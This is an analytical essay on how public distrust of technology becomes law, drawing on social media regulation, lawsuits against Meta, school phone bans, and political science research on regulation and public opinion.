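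The Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2023, regulates more of how the products work. Platforms may not use profiles of minors to target advertisements at them. The largest must assess and reduce the risks of their services and offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These laws are strong regulation, since they bind companies, carry penalties and have changed the product. Europeans' distrust of social media probably helped, but the EU also had a long tradition of data protection law, no equivalent of the First Amendment, and few large platforms of its own to protect. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 has required platforms to protect children from harmful content since July 2025.

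Australia chose a simpler rule. Since December 2025, major platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million), while children and parents face no penalty. The first official results, reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), are modest:

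| Share of Australian under-16s | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Use social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

About one in five of the accounts disappeared, but most children who had an account before the ban either kept it or opened another. The regulator blamed weak age checks and was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. In June the government announced plans to double the maximum fine.

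A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found even less change. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms three months into the ban, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but often the app just asked how old they were. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and didn't change among 12- and 13-year-olds. It rose among those over 16, whom the law doesn't cover, so the ban may have had a small effect that a before-and-after comparison would miss.

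Three months is too short to judge the ban, particularly while companies are barely enforcing it. But the early results matter for the argument that children are in a collective trap, because a ban can free them only if most of their friends leave social media too. With four in five still using it, a 14-year-old who obeys the law is in the same position as one who quits alone.

Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have also moved towards similar laws without waiting for better evidence. In the United States, a Pew survey of 9,750 adults found that 60% support a ban for under-16s and about 20% oppose it, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans support under-16 social media ban, poll shows*. In 2023, Ipsos found that most Americans opposed banning or limiting social media outright. The two results are compatible because the adults Pew surveyed would lose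 nothing themselves under a ban for under-16s.

### State laws and the courts

With Congress stuck, American states passed their own laws. Some required parents' consent before a teenager could open an account, and others required platforms to design their services with children in mind. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged many of them on free-speech grounds and often won. Federal judges blocked California's design law in 2023 and struck down Arkansas's consent law in 2025. *Federal Online Safety Legislation Hits Congress*, written for a law firm by Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), describes five years of "largely failed" state regulation. But the record was already becoming more mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while the case continued, though Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the law was probably unconstitutional.

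Lawsuits over harm to children did better, because lawyers found a way around Section 230. They argued that the apps were defective products. A girl who can't stop scrolling at 2 a.m. may have been harmed by endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, all of which the company designed, whatever other users happened to post. The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Hits Meta and YouTube with $3 Million Compensatory Verdict* (2026) credits this theory for its client's victory in Los Angeles, one of a series of results in 2026:

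| Date | Who sued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | A young woman in Los Angeles, against Meta and YouTube | Jury awards $6 million |
| March and August | New Mexico, against Meta, over child safety | $375 million penalty, then a $567 million fund and five years of supervised changes |
| May | A Kentucky school district, against four companies | All settle before trial |
| August | 47 states, against Meta | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with limits on teenagers' use |
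| October | New Mexico, against Meta, over privacy | Jury finds that Meta misled consumers; $25 billion |

The Los Angeles award was tiny for companies of this size. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, most of it against Meta. But the jury had found the companies negligent, and more than 2,300 similar cases were waiting in federal court. ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) notes that the verdict was the second against Meta in two days. Meta appealed in July, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). A higher court could still decide that the design of a feed is inseparable from the posts in it, which would make Section 230 relevant again.

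After newspapers reported on the 2021 leaks, a bipartisan group of attorneys general investigated Meta. In 2023, 29 states sued, accusing the company of designing addictive features and hiding their effects. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta settled about a week into the trial, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, and admitted no wrongdoing.

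The settlement generally limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, with no use between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default, and within a year be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart with a set level of accuracy. The court has approved the deal, so these duties are in force, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

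The settlement has gaps. It leaves the endless feed in place, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, but its recommendations won't be binding and the public probably won't see its reports. The payments are also smaller than they look, at roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the ten years they cover, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). Meta will pay less than $2 billion a year, compared with about $8 billion a year under the 1998 tobacco settlement, even before adjusting for inflation.

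Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions and payments, in which case it will also tighten its own limits on teenagers. It has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to accept these terms. Meta has a commercial reason to want its competitors under the same rules, because a platform that sends teenagers away after two hours loses them to any app that doesn't. Philip Morris had a similar reason to support federal regulation of tobacco in 2009.

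### Apathy, or regulation that came late?

At the end of 2026, American adults use social media under much the same federal rules as in 2018, except that platforms now have a duty to remove intimate images. Teenagers on Facebook and Instagram are covered by strong regulation that a court enforces. Teenagers on TikTok and YouTube are covered by whatever laws their state has passed and judges have allowed. Europeans of all ages are covered by strong regulation. Australia bans children from social media, but most of them evade the ban.

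The American outcome looks most like apathy among adults. Their use of social media barely changed after two major scandals and a well-known boycott. More than 1,000 advertisers joined a month-long boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, but the company's revenue that quarter was still 22% higher than a year earlier. Congress failed to pass a general privacy law, even though it passed a bill on intimate images almost unanimously, and few voters seem to have punished anyone for that failure.

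Harm to children did lead to sustained campaigning. Parents whose children had died after bullying, sexual blackmail or other harm online organised. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after cyberbullying, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times. In June 2026, parents like her helped persuade House negotiators to let states keep stricter child-safety laws. The attorneys general reached a settlement five years after the documents leaked. That was quick compared with tobacco, where the Master Settlement Agreement came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report.

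For minors, the better reading is therefore that regulation was delayed and came through child protection. This also fits the history of tobacco, where stricter measures came once campaigners could point to victims who had not chosen the risk. But tobacco regulators had strong proof that smoking kills, and the evidence that social media causes harm is much weaker. In late 2023 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The states suing Meta relied more on what its employees had written about its products and what it had told parents.

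New Mexico's $25 billion privacy case against Meta is the main sign that adults may benefit too. Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, who thought the verdict might be the largest a single state had ever won against the company. The award equals about an eighth of Meta's 2025 revenue, and New Mexico has only around 2 million people. If the verdict survives an appeal, other states will have a strong reason to bring similar cases; otherwise, American regulation of social media will continue to focus mostly on protecting teenagers.

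### Has the anger carried over to AI?

Some observers think Americans distrust AI partly because of what social media did. At one event, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily linked frustration with AI to longstanding distrust of large technology companies, particularly social media platforms (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The idea is plausible because Meta and Google make AI models and run social networks.

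The best evidence is the timing of the distrust. When Ipsos polled Americans about six months after ChatGPT's release, only 16% had used generative AI, yet 75% did not trust the companies developing it to act in the public's interest. Most of these people had never used the product, so their distrust must have come from somewhere else. Respondents also wanted companies rather than the government to take the lead on AI, much as they did on social media.

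However, people could have learned to distrust AI companies from films, news about job losses, or the companies' own warnings about the technology. Job loss is one of the most common worries about AI, and social media gave people little reason for it. A proper test would follow the same people over several years to see whether those who had turned against Facebook by 2021 were more likely to turn against AI later. Polls that compare the two technologies at a single moment can't show whether distrust spread from social media to AI or reflects a general dislike of big companies.

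The carry-over from social media to AI is easier to see among politicians and lawyers. In one speech, the senator who attacked the House draft of the Kids Online Safety Act condemned both AI companies and social media companies over chatbots that hold sexual conversations with children. The KIDS Act would require parental controls for both chatbots and social networks. Tech Justice Law, a group whose director criticised the Meta settlement for relying too much on parents, has also helped families sue chatbot makers. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers would not get the five to seven years that social media companies had to work out how to treat children.

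These people have carried over a method along with the anger. They look for a child who was harmed, a design choice that contributed, and documents showing what the company knew. This method works well against a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, but it is much harder to use against a model that might one day help someone build a biological weapon, because there is no victim yet to bring the case.

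## What happened with smartphones?

Most Americans think well of smartphones, but more than half think they spend too much time on theirs. Legislators responded by restricting where and when people may use phones, mainly while driving and at school, but placed almost no limits on the phones themselves. Even when strictly enforced, these rules bind drivers and students rather than companies, so they aren't strong regulation of the product.

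### A product people like and overuse

The share of American adults who own a smartphone rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). Almost all adults under 50 own one, as do 80% of adults in households with incomes below $30,000.

Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, found that 53% of adults thought they used their smartphone too much and 36% thought they used it about the right amount. Among adults under 30, 70% thought they used it too much. In the past year 45% of adults had tried to cut back, but only a quarter of those considered themselves very or extremely successful. People were also quite specific about what their phones did for them:

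| Effect of using a smartphone on | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| How informed they are | 73% | 3% |
| How connected they feel to others | 51% | 12% |
| How productive they are | 30% | 34% |
| Their mood | 18% | 22% |
| How much they sleep | 5% | 41% |

People can want to use their phones less without distrusting them. YouGov's *For many Americans, their smartphone is the last thing they see* reports that 53% of Americans wanted to spend less time looking at screens, but only 23% thought screen time had a bad effect on their lives. At least 30% of adults therefore wanted less screen time without thinking it had a bad effect on them. They may want more willpower, or a charger outside the bedroom, and have no complaint to bring to a legislator.

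Parents worry about their children's phones too, but they are divided over what to do. In a survey reported in The Star's *Most teens report feeling happy or peaceful when they go without smartphones* (2024), 47% of parents limited their teenager's phone time and 48% did not. Nearly four in ten argued with their teenager about it at least sometimes, and a school ban shifts some of that dispute from parents to schools.

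Few adults have given up their smartphones. Well over 200 million American adults own one. Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I’ll take my iPod (if I can find it)* describes a fashion for flip phones and old music players, but the online forum on digital minimalism it mentions has only about 169,000 visitors a week.

### Phones at the wheel

Restrictions on drivers began before the smartphone. In 1997 Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani published a study of 699 Toronto drivers with mobile phones who had been in a collision. They compared each driver's calls just before the crash with their calls at a similar time on an earlier day. The risk of a collision was about four times as high during or shortly after a call, and hands-free phones were no safer than hand-held ones.

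New York became the first state to ban hand-held calls while driving in 2001, and Washington the first to ban texting in 2007. Nearly every state now bans texting at the wheel, and more than half ban holding a phone. But no state bans hands-free calls for all drivers, although the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended such a ban in 2011. Legislators restricted the phone use that police can see and drivers can easily give up, though nothing in the Toronto study suggested that it was more dangerous than the rest.

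They also left phone makers alone. In 2014 a driver who told police he had been using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car in Texas and killed five-year-old Moriah Modisette. Her parents sued Apple, which had patented a way to lock a driver's phone but had not put it into the iPhone. They had the same kind of evidence as the plaintiffs in the later cases against Meta, but a California appeal court rejected their claim in 2018 because the driver was much more directly responsible than Apple. Federal regulators proposed voluntary guidelines for a simplified "driver mode" in 2016 but never finished them.

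### Forty states in three years

As recently as 2018, American schools mostly let each teacher decide how to handle phones, according to *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026). Florida passed the first statewide law in 2023, and 22 states adopted laws or policies in 2025 alone. By late October 2026, at least 40 states and the District of Columbia required school districts to ban or restrict students' phones, according to the regularly updated tally *Which States Ban or Restrict Cellphones in Schools?* (Prothero, Langreo and Klein, 2024). Other counts differ because some state laws only require districts to write a policy. In March 2026, Ballotpedia's *Kansas becomes thirty-third state to enact a K-12 cellphone ban* (2026) counted 33 states with bans and 41 with some law on phones in school.

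Other countries moved almost as fast. UNESCO's education monitoring team found national bans in 24% of countries in June 2023. That share reached 40% (79 education systems) by the end of 2024, according to GEM Report's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025), and 58% (114 systems) by March 2026, according to Business Today's *Not just distraction* (2026). In November 2026 the Danish government announced it would propose a ban starting in the 2027 school year, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban mobile phones in schools by 2027* (2026).

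The American laws have support from both parties. Republican governors signed bans in Florida and Indiana, and Democratic governors signed them in Michigan and New Jersey. In a July 2026 Change Research poll of registered voters, 91% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats supported restrictions or bans (*80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools*, 2026).

Support depends on how strict the ban is. Gottfried (2026), in *More Americans now support than oppose all-day school cellphone bans*, tracked two versions over three years:

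| Share of US adults who support a ban | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During class | 68% | 74% | 77% |
| For the entire school day | 36% | 44% | 48% |

Most people supported mild phone restrictions before most states had acted, and support for strict ones grew as the laws spread. Support for smoking restrictions followed the same pattern. We can't tell from the polls whether the laws changed people's minds, because three years of press coverage could have done the same.

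Classrooms have also changed less than the number of states would suggest. In a February 2026 survey, 39% of middle and high school students had to keep their phones away all day, 48% could use them at lunch or between classes, and 13% had no schoolwide restriction. About half could keep the phone in a pocket or bag as long as nobody saw it.

Some parents object to school phone bans because they could not reach their children during a shooting. PBS's *A majority of U.S. states now have laws banning or regulating cellphones* quotes Tinya Brown, whose daughter attended a Georgia high school where a shooting killed two students and two teachers. She said parents learned what was happening only through text messages. Most lawmakers responded by supporting phone access in emergencies, at least once the immediate danger has passed. This was a small concession, because the bans still applied on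 ordinary days.

### Do school bans work?

In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), David Figlio, an economist who has studied Florida's ban, said the evidence behind the laws was "largely people's hunches". Newer, better evidence is less encouraging than the laws' political support would suggest.

The largest American study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), covers lockable pouches, which hold a student's phone until the end of the school day. It compares changes in schools that adopted pouches with changes over the same years in similar schools that did not. Its test-score analysis includes 1,777 adopting schools and roughly 40,000 others. The pouches clearly reduced phone use. Teachers estimated that the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, and location signals from phones on campus fell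 by about 30% by the third year. Those signals also come from adults' phones and from phones locked in pouches, so students' use probably fell by more.

Test scores hardly changed. Allcott and colleagues found an average effect of −0.002 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' results are spread, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a gain above about 0.008. High school maths scores rose by 0.024, enough to move a typical student up about one place in a ranking of 100. Middle school scores fell by about half as much. Attendance and reported online bullying didn't measurably change.

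A perfectly enforced ban might do more, since students can get round the pouches. Allcott and colleagues calculated that eliminating phone use would raise scores by at most 0.04 standard deviations, even if the pouches had cut it by only 20%. This assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the reduction in phone use.

The results on wellbeing are more hopeful but much less certain, partly because far fewer schools supplied wellbeing surveys than test scores. Students' wellbeing fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the third it was 0.16 standard deviations above that of the comparison schools. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then subsided. The first-year drop in wellbeing came mainly from schools that adopted pouches recently, and the later gain came from the earliest adopters, so the two groups may have reacted differently rather than both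 going through disruption and then improvement.

Florida's results were somewhat better. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examined one of the ten largest school districts in the country, which required students to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day. Since the ban covered every school, the study compared schools where students had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. By the spring of the second year, test scores had risen by 1.1 percentiles more in the heavy-use schools. This probably understates the benefit, because the comparison schools had a ban too. Unexcused absences also fell, which might explain nearly half of the gain in middle and high schools. But suspensions rose by 12% in the first year, and in-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%.

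Research from other countries, as summarised by Allcott and colleagues, is mixed:

| Where schools restricted phones | Attainment | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| England | Higher scores, especially for weaker students | |
| Sweden | No effect | |
| Norway | Better grades for girls | Less bullying, fewer mental health consultations |
| Spain | Higher scores on an international test | Less bullying |
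| Rio de Janeiro | Higher scores | |
| Chile (single classrooms) | No measurable effect | Slightly less phone use in class |
| India (higher education) | Better grades | No significant change in wellbeing |

*School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in England, at 20 schools that banned recreational phone use and 10 that allowed it, and found no significant difference in wellbeing. Average wellbeing was half a point lower in the restrictive schools, on a scale where pupils' scores had a standard deviation of 9 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2 points lower to 1 point higher, so a large benefit is unlikely. But the study compared schools at a single time, and schools with unhappier pupils may have been quicker to ban phones.

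Prinstein and Evans read the research more favourably, as showing small but meaningful academic gains that take a year or two to appear. They also point out that no published study has tested a phone ban combined with limits on entertainment on school laptops. A student who loses her phone but watches videos on her laptop instead gains little. The bans probably help some students a little, but they make the first year difficult. Most legislators voted before even this much evidence was available.

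### Did phones make teenagers unhappy?

Much of the enthusiasm for bans came from the larger claim that smartphones caused the decline in adolescent mental health. Figlio and Özek cite figures showing that depression among American adolescents nearly doubled, from 8.1% in 2009 to 15.9% in 2019. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that phones and social media were a major cause, because they took time from sleep and friends and fragmented attention. The timing fits, since teenagers in several countries got smartphones in the same years that their mental health worsened. Some experiments and natural experiments also support Haidt. Adults who left Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier (by 0.09 standard deviations), and students' mental health worsened at American colleges as Facebook became available there.

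Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that many other things changed in those years, and that unhappy teenagers may use their phones more. In a 2019 analysis of data on more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. More screening by doctors may also explain part of the recorded rise in mental illness.

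Haidt's side has a good answer to the small correlations. If phones changed the social life of a whole school, a girl without one would suffer too, and comparing her with her classmates would miss the harm. This kind of collective trap is hard to test because it requires comparing whole groups of teenagers with and without phones. School bans come close, but they don't restrict phone use on evenings and weekends, so weak results from bans don't rule out that phones caused the decline.

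Classroom distraction gave legislators enough reason to want phones put away during class, whether or not the dispute was settled. In a 2024 survey, 72% of public high school teachers called phone distraction a major problem in their classrooms.

### Why legislators left the product alone

Most voters give up nothing under a school phone ban. Allcott and colleagues asked parents and their children about keeping students' phones in pouches all day, and scored the answers from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support). Parents averaged 0.37, while the students, most of whom were too young to vote, averaged −0.35. Among adults in Gottfried's survey, those under 30 were the least supportive of an all-day ban, at 28%, perhaps because they could most easily imagine being subject to one.

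The students' opposition also complicates the idea that they are in a collective trap. A schoolwide ban removes the fear of missing out during the day, since everyone else's phone is locked away too. Yet students opposed the pouches even though they expected modest improvements in mental health and friendships.

Enforcement was local and needed no new agency, because teachers already confiscated things and police already stopped cars. States could therefore copy one another quickly without waiting for Congress. Education Week (2026) reported that some members of Congress have suggested only better reporting on the devices' effects, while others have suggested national restrictions. The burden of enforcement fell on schools, which led to the extra suspensions.

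Phone companies had little reason to fight school bans, which cover about seven hours on roughly 180 days a year, and parents still buy the phone. By contrast, a law limiting what smartphones could do would have affected nine in ten adults, including the 16% who own a smartphone but have no home broadband (29% in the poorest households). Many complaints about phones were also about particular apps, so people directed their demands for product changes at social media companies instead, as with minimum-age laws.

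### The fear that would have required a different phone

Putting phones in bags at school could not address worries about radiation. In 1993 David Reynard of Florida said on national television that his wife's mobile phone had caused her fatal brain tumour, and shares in phone companies fell. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic", a category it uses when the evidence is limited.

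San Francisco passed a law in 2010 requiring shops to display phones' radiation levels, and Berkeley required a safety notice in 2015. The industry's trade association sued both cities. San Francisco gave up in 2013, and in 2020 a federal judge ruled that federal law pre-empted Berkeley's notice. In 1996, Congress had already barred local governments from refusing phone masts because of radiation if the masts met federal limits. Anti-smoking campaigners had been able to start with friendly city councils, but this route was mostly closed to campaigners against phone radiation.

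They also lacked proof. Brain cancer rates did not rise in step with phone use, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between phones and brain cancer. Weak rules may therefore have been the right response. Phones do have to meet binding radiation limits, and in 2023 France halted sales of the iPhone 12 until Apple updated its software to comply. But American and European authorities set their limits in the 1990s, before smartphones, and decades of public worry did little to tighten them.

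## What turns public distrust into law?

Decades of worry about phone radiation led to hardly any new law, while complaints about phones in class led most states to restrict them within three years. The number of worried people can't explain the difference. Political scientists have looked at whom a rule would burden, how closely voters follow the issue, whether something shocking has just happened, and how much politicians care what the majority wants. Trust plays only a small part in most of this work. Researchers who have directly studied trust disagree about whether distrust makes people want more or less government action.

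### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, reviewed the book that sets this out, *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Each combination has its own kind of politics:

| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
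| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | Bans on phones in class |
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Taxi companies against Uber |
| Many people | A few | Client politics | The 1965 cigarette label law, which protected companies from stricter rules |
| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial politics | Safety standards for cars |

Rules on mass-market products mostly belong to entrepreneurial politics, because a few companies pay and millions of people benefit a little. Such rules are hard to pass because a carmaker facing a $100 million redesign will send lobbyists to Washington, while a driver whose risk of dying would fall slightly won't write a letter. Wilson expected the companies to win unless a "policy entrepreneur" did the organising that the public wouldn't do for itself, usually with the help of a scandal or crisis. One such entrepreneur was John Banzhaf, the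 lawyer who got anti-smoking messages onto American television. On this account, distrust among millions of users has little effect on law until somebody organises on their behalf.

DeLong cites an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows who will bear the costs or get the benefits, as is often the case with new technologies. Each side can then offer its own account of who will bear the costs, and the politics depends on which account people believe.

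### When voters are not watching

*Quiet politics and business power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules. In Japan and the European countries Culpepper studied, political parties mostly left the subject to organised managers, who got the rules they wanted. Skilled lobbying and legislators' deference helped the managers more than campaign donations did. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes Culpepper's summary that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

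If Culpepper is right, distrust that people express only in surveys should have little effect. Officials who draft a technical rule in a meeting with company experts won't feel pressure from voters who don't know about the meeting. Once voters pay attention, distrust should matter more, because companies find it harder to present themselves as neutral experts.

Attention gives weaker groups a chance to win but doesn't guarantee that they will. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes two Swiss referendum campaigns. Voters approved limits on executive pay even though the business community was united against them. A proposed inheritance tax failed after business associations changed people's minds about who would pay, persuading the press and much of the public that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms.

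Companies are also weaker when they disagree. After the 2008 financial crisis, once the British government had clearly decided to restructure large banks, each bank lobbied over its own problems instead of defending the industry. Meta wants TikTok and YouTube to face the same limits on teenagers' use, which creates a similar division.

### Shocks, and what is left when attention fades

A focusing event, such as an oil spill, can make people pay attention to an issue almost overnight. The political scientist Thomas Birkland limited the term to sudden, uncommon events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of worse harm, where the harm is concentrated in one place or community and the public learns of it at the same time as officials.

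Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, consider this definition of a focusing event too narrow. It would exclude the 2008 crisis, because the crisis harmed people everywhere and some bankers saw it coming. They also count corporate scandals, so a leaked document could start the process of turning distrust into law even without an accident.

The researchers tested the idea on 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In March 2023 the participants answered questions about their politics. About ten days later they read either an article on the Cambridge Analytica scandal or a neutral one about a retailer such as Office Depot. The researchers then scored their support for technology regulation from 1 to 5, using four questions, one of which mentioned that regulation might lead to fewer innovations like the iPhone.

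The scandal article raised support for regulation in every country, by 0.32 points in the United States and 0.10 in Britain. People on the right reacted about as much as people on the left. Strong support rose from 36% to 50% among centrists and conservatives who read it, and from 53% to 63% among progressives. Readers also became angrier and considered the issue more important to them personally.

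This is good evidence that a scandal can change minds across party lines, but weaker evidence that it leads to new laws. Participants read a single article, with no rebuttal from the company and no competing news. After the real scandal broke in 2018, Congress passed no general privacy law.

Much depends on whether somebody has a bill ready when a scandal breaks. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, an interview with Grossmann (2026), Culpepper gave the example of Edward Snowden's 2013 leak of documents about how American and British intelligence agencies obtained data from technology companies. The European Parliament was already working on a privacy bill, which company lobbyists were filling with exceptions. The leak made those exceptions hard to defend, and the bill became the General Data Protection Regulation. The Obama administration had no bill ready, and by the time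 it had drafted one, the anger had faded. Consultation with technology companies had weakened the proposal so much that privacy campaigners didn't want it either.

For a scandal to lead to law, people also have to draw roughly the same lesson from it. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, Democrats and Republicans agreed that its founder was a fraud but disagreed about what had allowed the fraud. Prospect reported that 31% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans blamed a lack of regulation. The share was 42% among Democrats who first heard the news from a left-leaning outlet and 12% among Republicans who heard it from a right-leaning one. The review raises the question of whether scandals that unite the public are already a thing of the past. The Cambridge Analytica experiment can't settle this because it gave all participants in a country the same article.

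Public attention to a problem rarely lasts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists the five stages of the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. First, a problem exists but few people notice it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Third, people realise what they would have to give up to solve it. Fourth, they gradually lose interest, and fifth, the issue settles into a long period of little attention. When the problem comes from a product that most people use, reformers are probably especially likely to lose support at the third stage, because the people who want the problem solved would also have to change their own habits.

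The 1985 study tested part of the theory on American government organisations. It found that organisational activity was greatest at or just after the peak of public concern. Governments can therefore act before attention fades, and an agency they create may outlast that attention.

But companies keep lobbying after voters lose interest. A 2010 Senate investigation into Goldman Sachs exposed emails mocking a "shitty deal" the bank was selling to clients, and within days Republicans stopped blocking the Dodd-Frank financial reform. In 2018 Congress exempted a group of smaller banks from some of the law's requirements. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. California's privacy campaigners tried to prevent such rollbacks. After companies began weakening the state's 2018 privacy law, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart put a stricter one on the ballot, worded so that legislators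 could strengthen it but not weaken it. It passed in 2020 with about 56% of the vote.

### How closely does policy follow the majority?

In theory, politicians should respond to public opinion even without a scandal, because a majority can vote them out. The political scientist Martin Gilens tested this with survey questions on 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, he estimated support among people with low, middle and high incomes, then checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

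*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, while affluent people and business groups have a lot. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

Critics accept most of the data but dispute the conclusion about average citizens. "Affluent" here means at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,000 a year for a family in 2022. Enns (2026) points out in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn that. Affluent people's opinions are also very similar to those of people with middle incomes (the correlation is 0.94), so it is hard to tell which group politicians are listening to.

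Gilens tried to solve this problem by looking only at proposals where support in two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this creates a statistical illusion. Suppose Congress gives rich and poor equal weight and considers two bills. A tax cut has the support of 60% of the rich and 40% of the poor, and a student grant has the support of 40% of the rich and 60% of the poor. Average support is 50% for both, so they are equally likely to pass. A researcher who compared them would see that the grant had 20 points more support from the poor but no better chance of passing, and might conclude that Congress ignores the poor.

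In Gilens's data, proposals that affluent people liked more than poor people did were also more likely to pass in general. This made the affluent look influential and everyone else irrelevant. Enns analysed the public as a whole and found that its support predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups. On a common scale, the estimate was 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

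Scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether ordinary citizens influence policy independently of the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied to an earlier critique by Enns, arguing that ordinary citizens often get what they want only because the affluent want it too. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that even when the two groups disagree, policy matches the preferences of ordinary Americans almost as often. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, also challenged the claim that Gilens and Page had measured each group's independent influence.

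Enns makes the stronger case about average citizens, though the data can't be used to measure how much influence billionaires have. The data also cover only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, so a rule that never reaches the agenda doesn't count as a defeat. Either way, majority support raises a law's chance of passing, but not enough to make it probable. Marshall's figures for tobacco measures are consistent with this.

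### Does distrust make people want more government or less?

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) found that countries whose people trust each other less have more regulation. It measured distrust with the World Values Survey, which asks whether most people can be trusted or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". One of its measures of regulation was the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Across up to 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in that number. Nordic and English-speaking countries tended to have high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries tended to have low trust and many steps.

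The puzzle is why people would want more regulation from governments they also distrust. Aghion and colleagues explain it with a simple model. Each person could start a business producing something worth between 0 and 1, or ½ on average. Honest people's businesses harm nobody, but a dishonest person's business causes harm worth *e* to society, for example through pollution. If a share *α* of people are honest, total output without regulation, after subtracting the harm, is

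½ − (1 − *α*)*e*.

Under regulation, people need an official's permission to open a business. The model assumes that *e* is greater than ½ and that officials can't tell who is honest, so an honest official refuses everyone. A dishonest official demands a bribe of ½, which only dishonest people with fairly productive businesses will pay. Output is then

½(1 − *α*)²(¾ − *e*).

If *e* is 1 and everyone is honest, output is ½ without regulation and 0 with it, so people vote against regulation. If everyone is dishonest, output is −½ without regulation and −⅛ with it, because corrupt officials still keep out the half of harmful businesses whose owners can't afford the bribe. Aghion and colleagues summarize this as "Government is bad, but business is worse." With these numbers, people prefer regulation once more than about 54% of the population is dishonest.

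The model also implies that regulation can preserve distrust, since children who expect to live among bribe-takers have little reason to grow up honest. The correlation between distrust and regulation across countries therefore can't show how much each causes the other.

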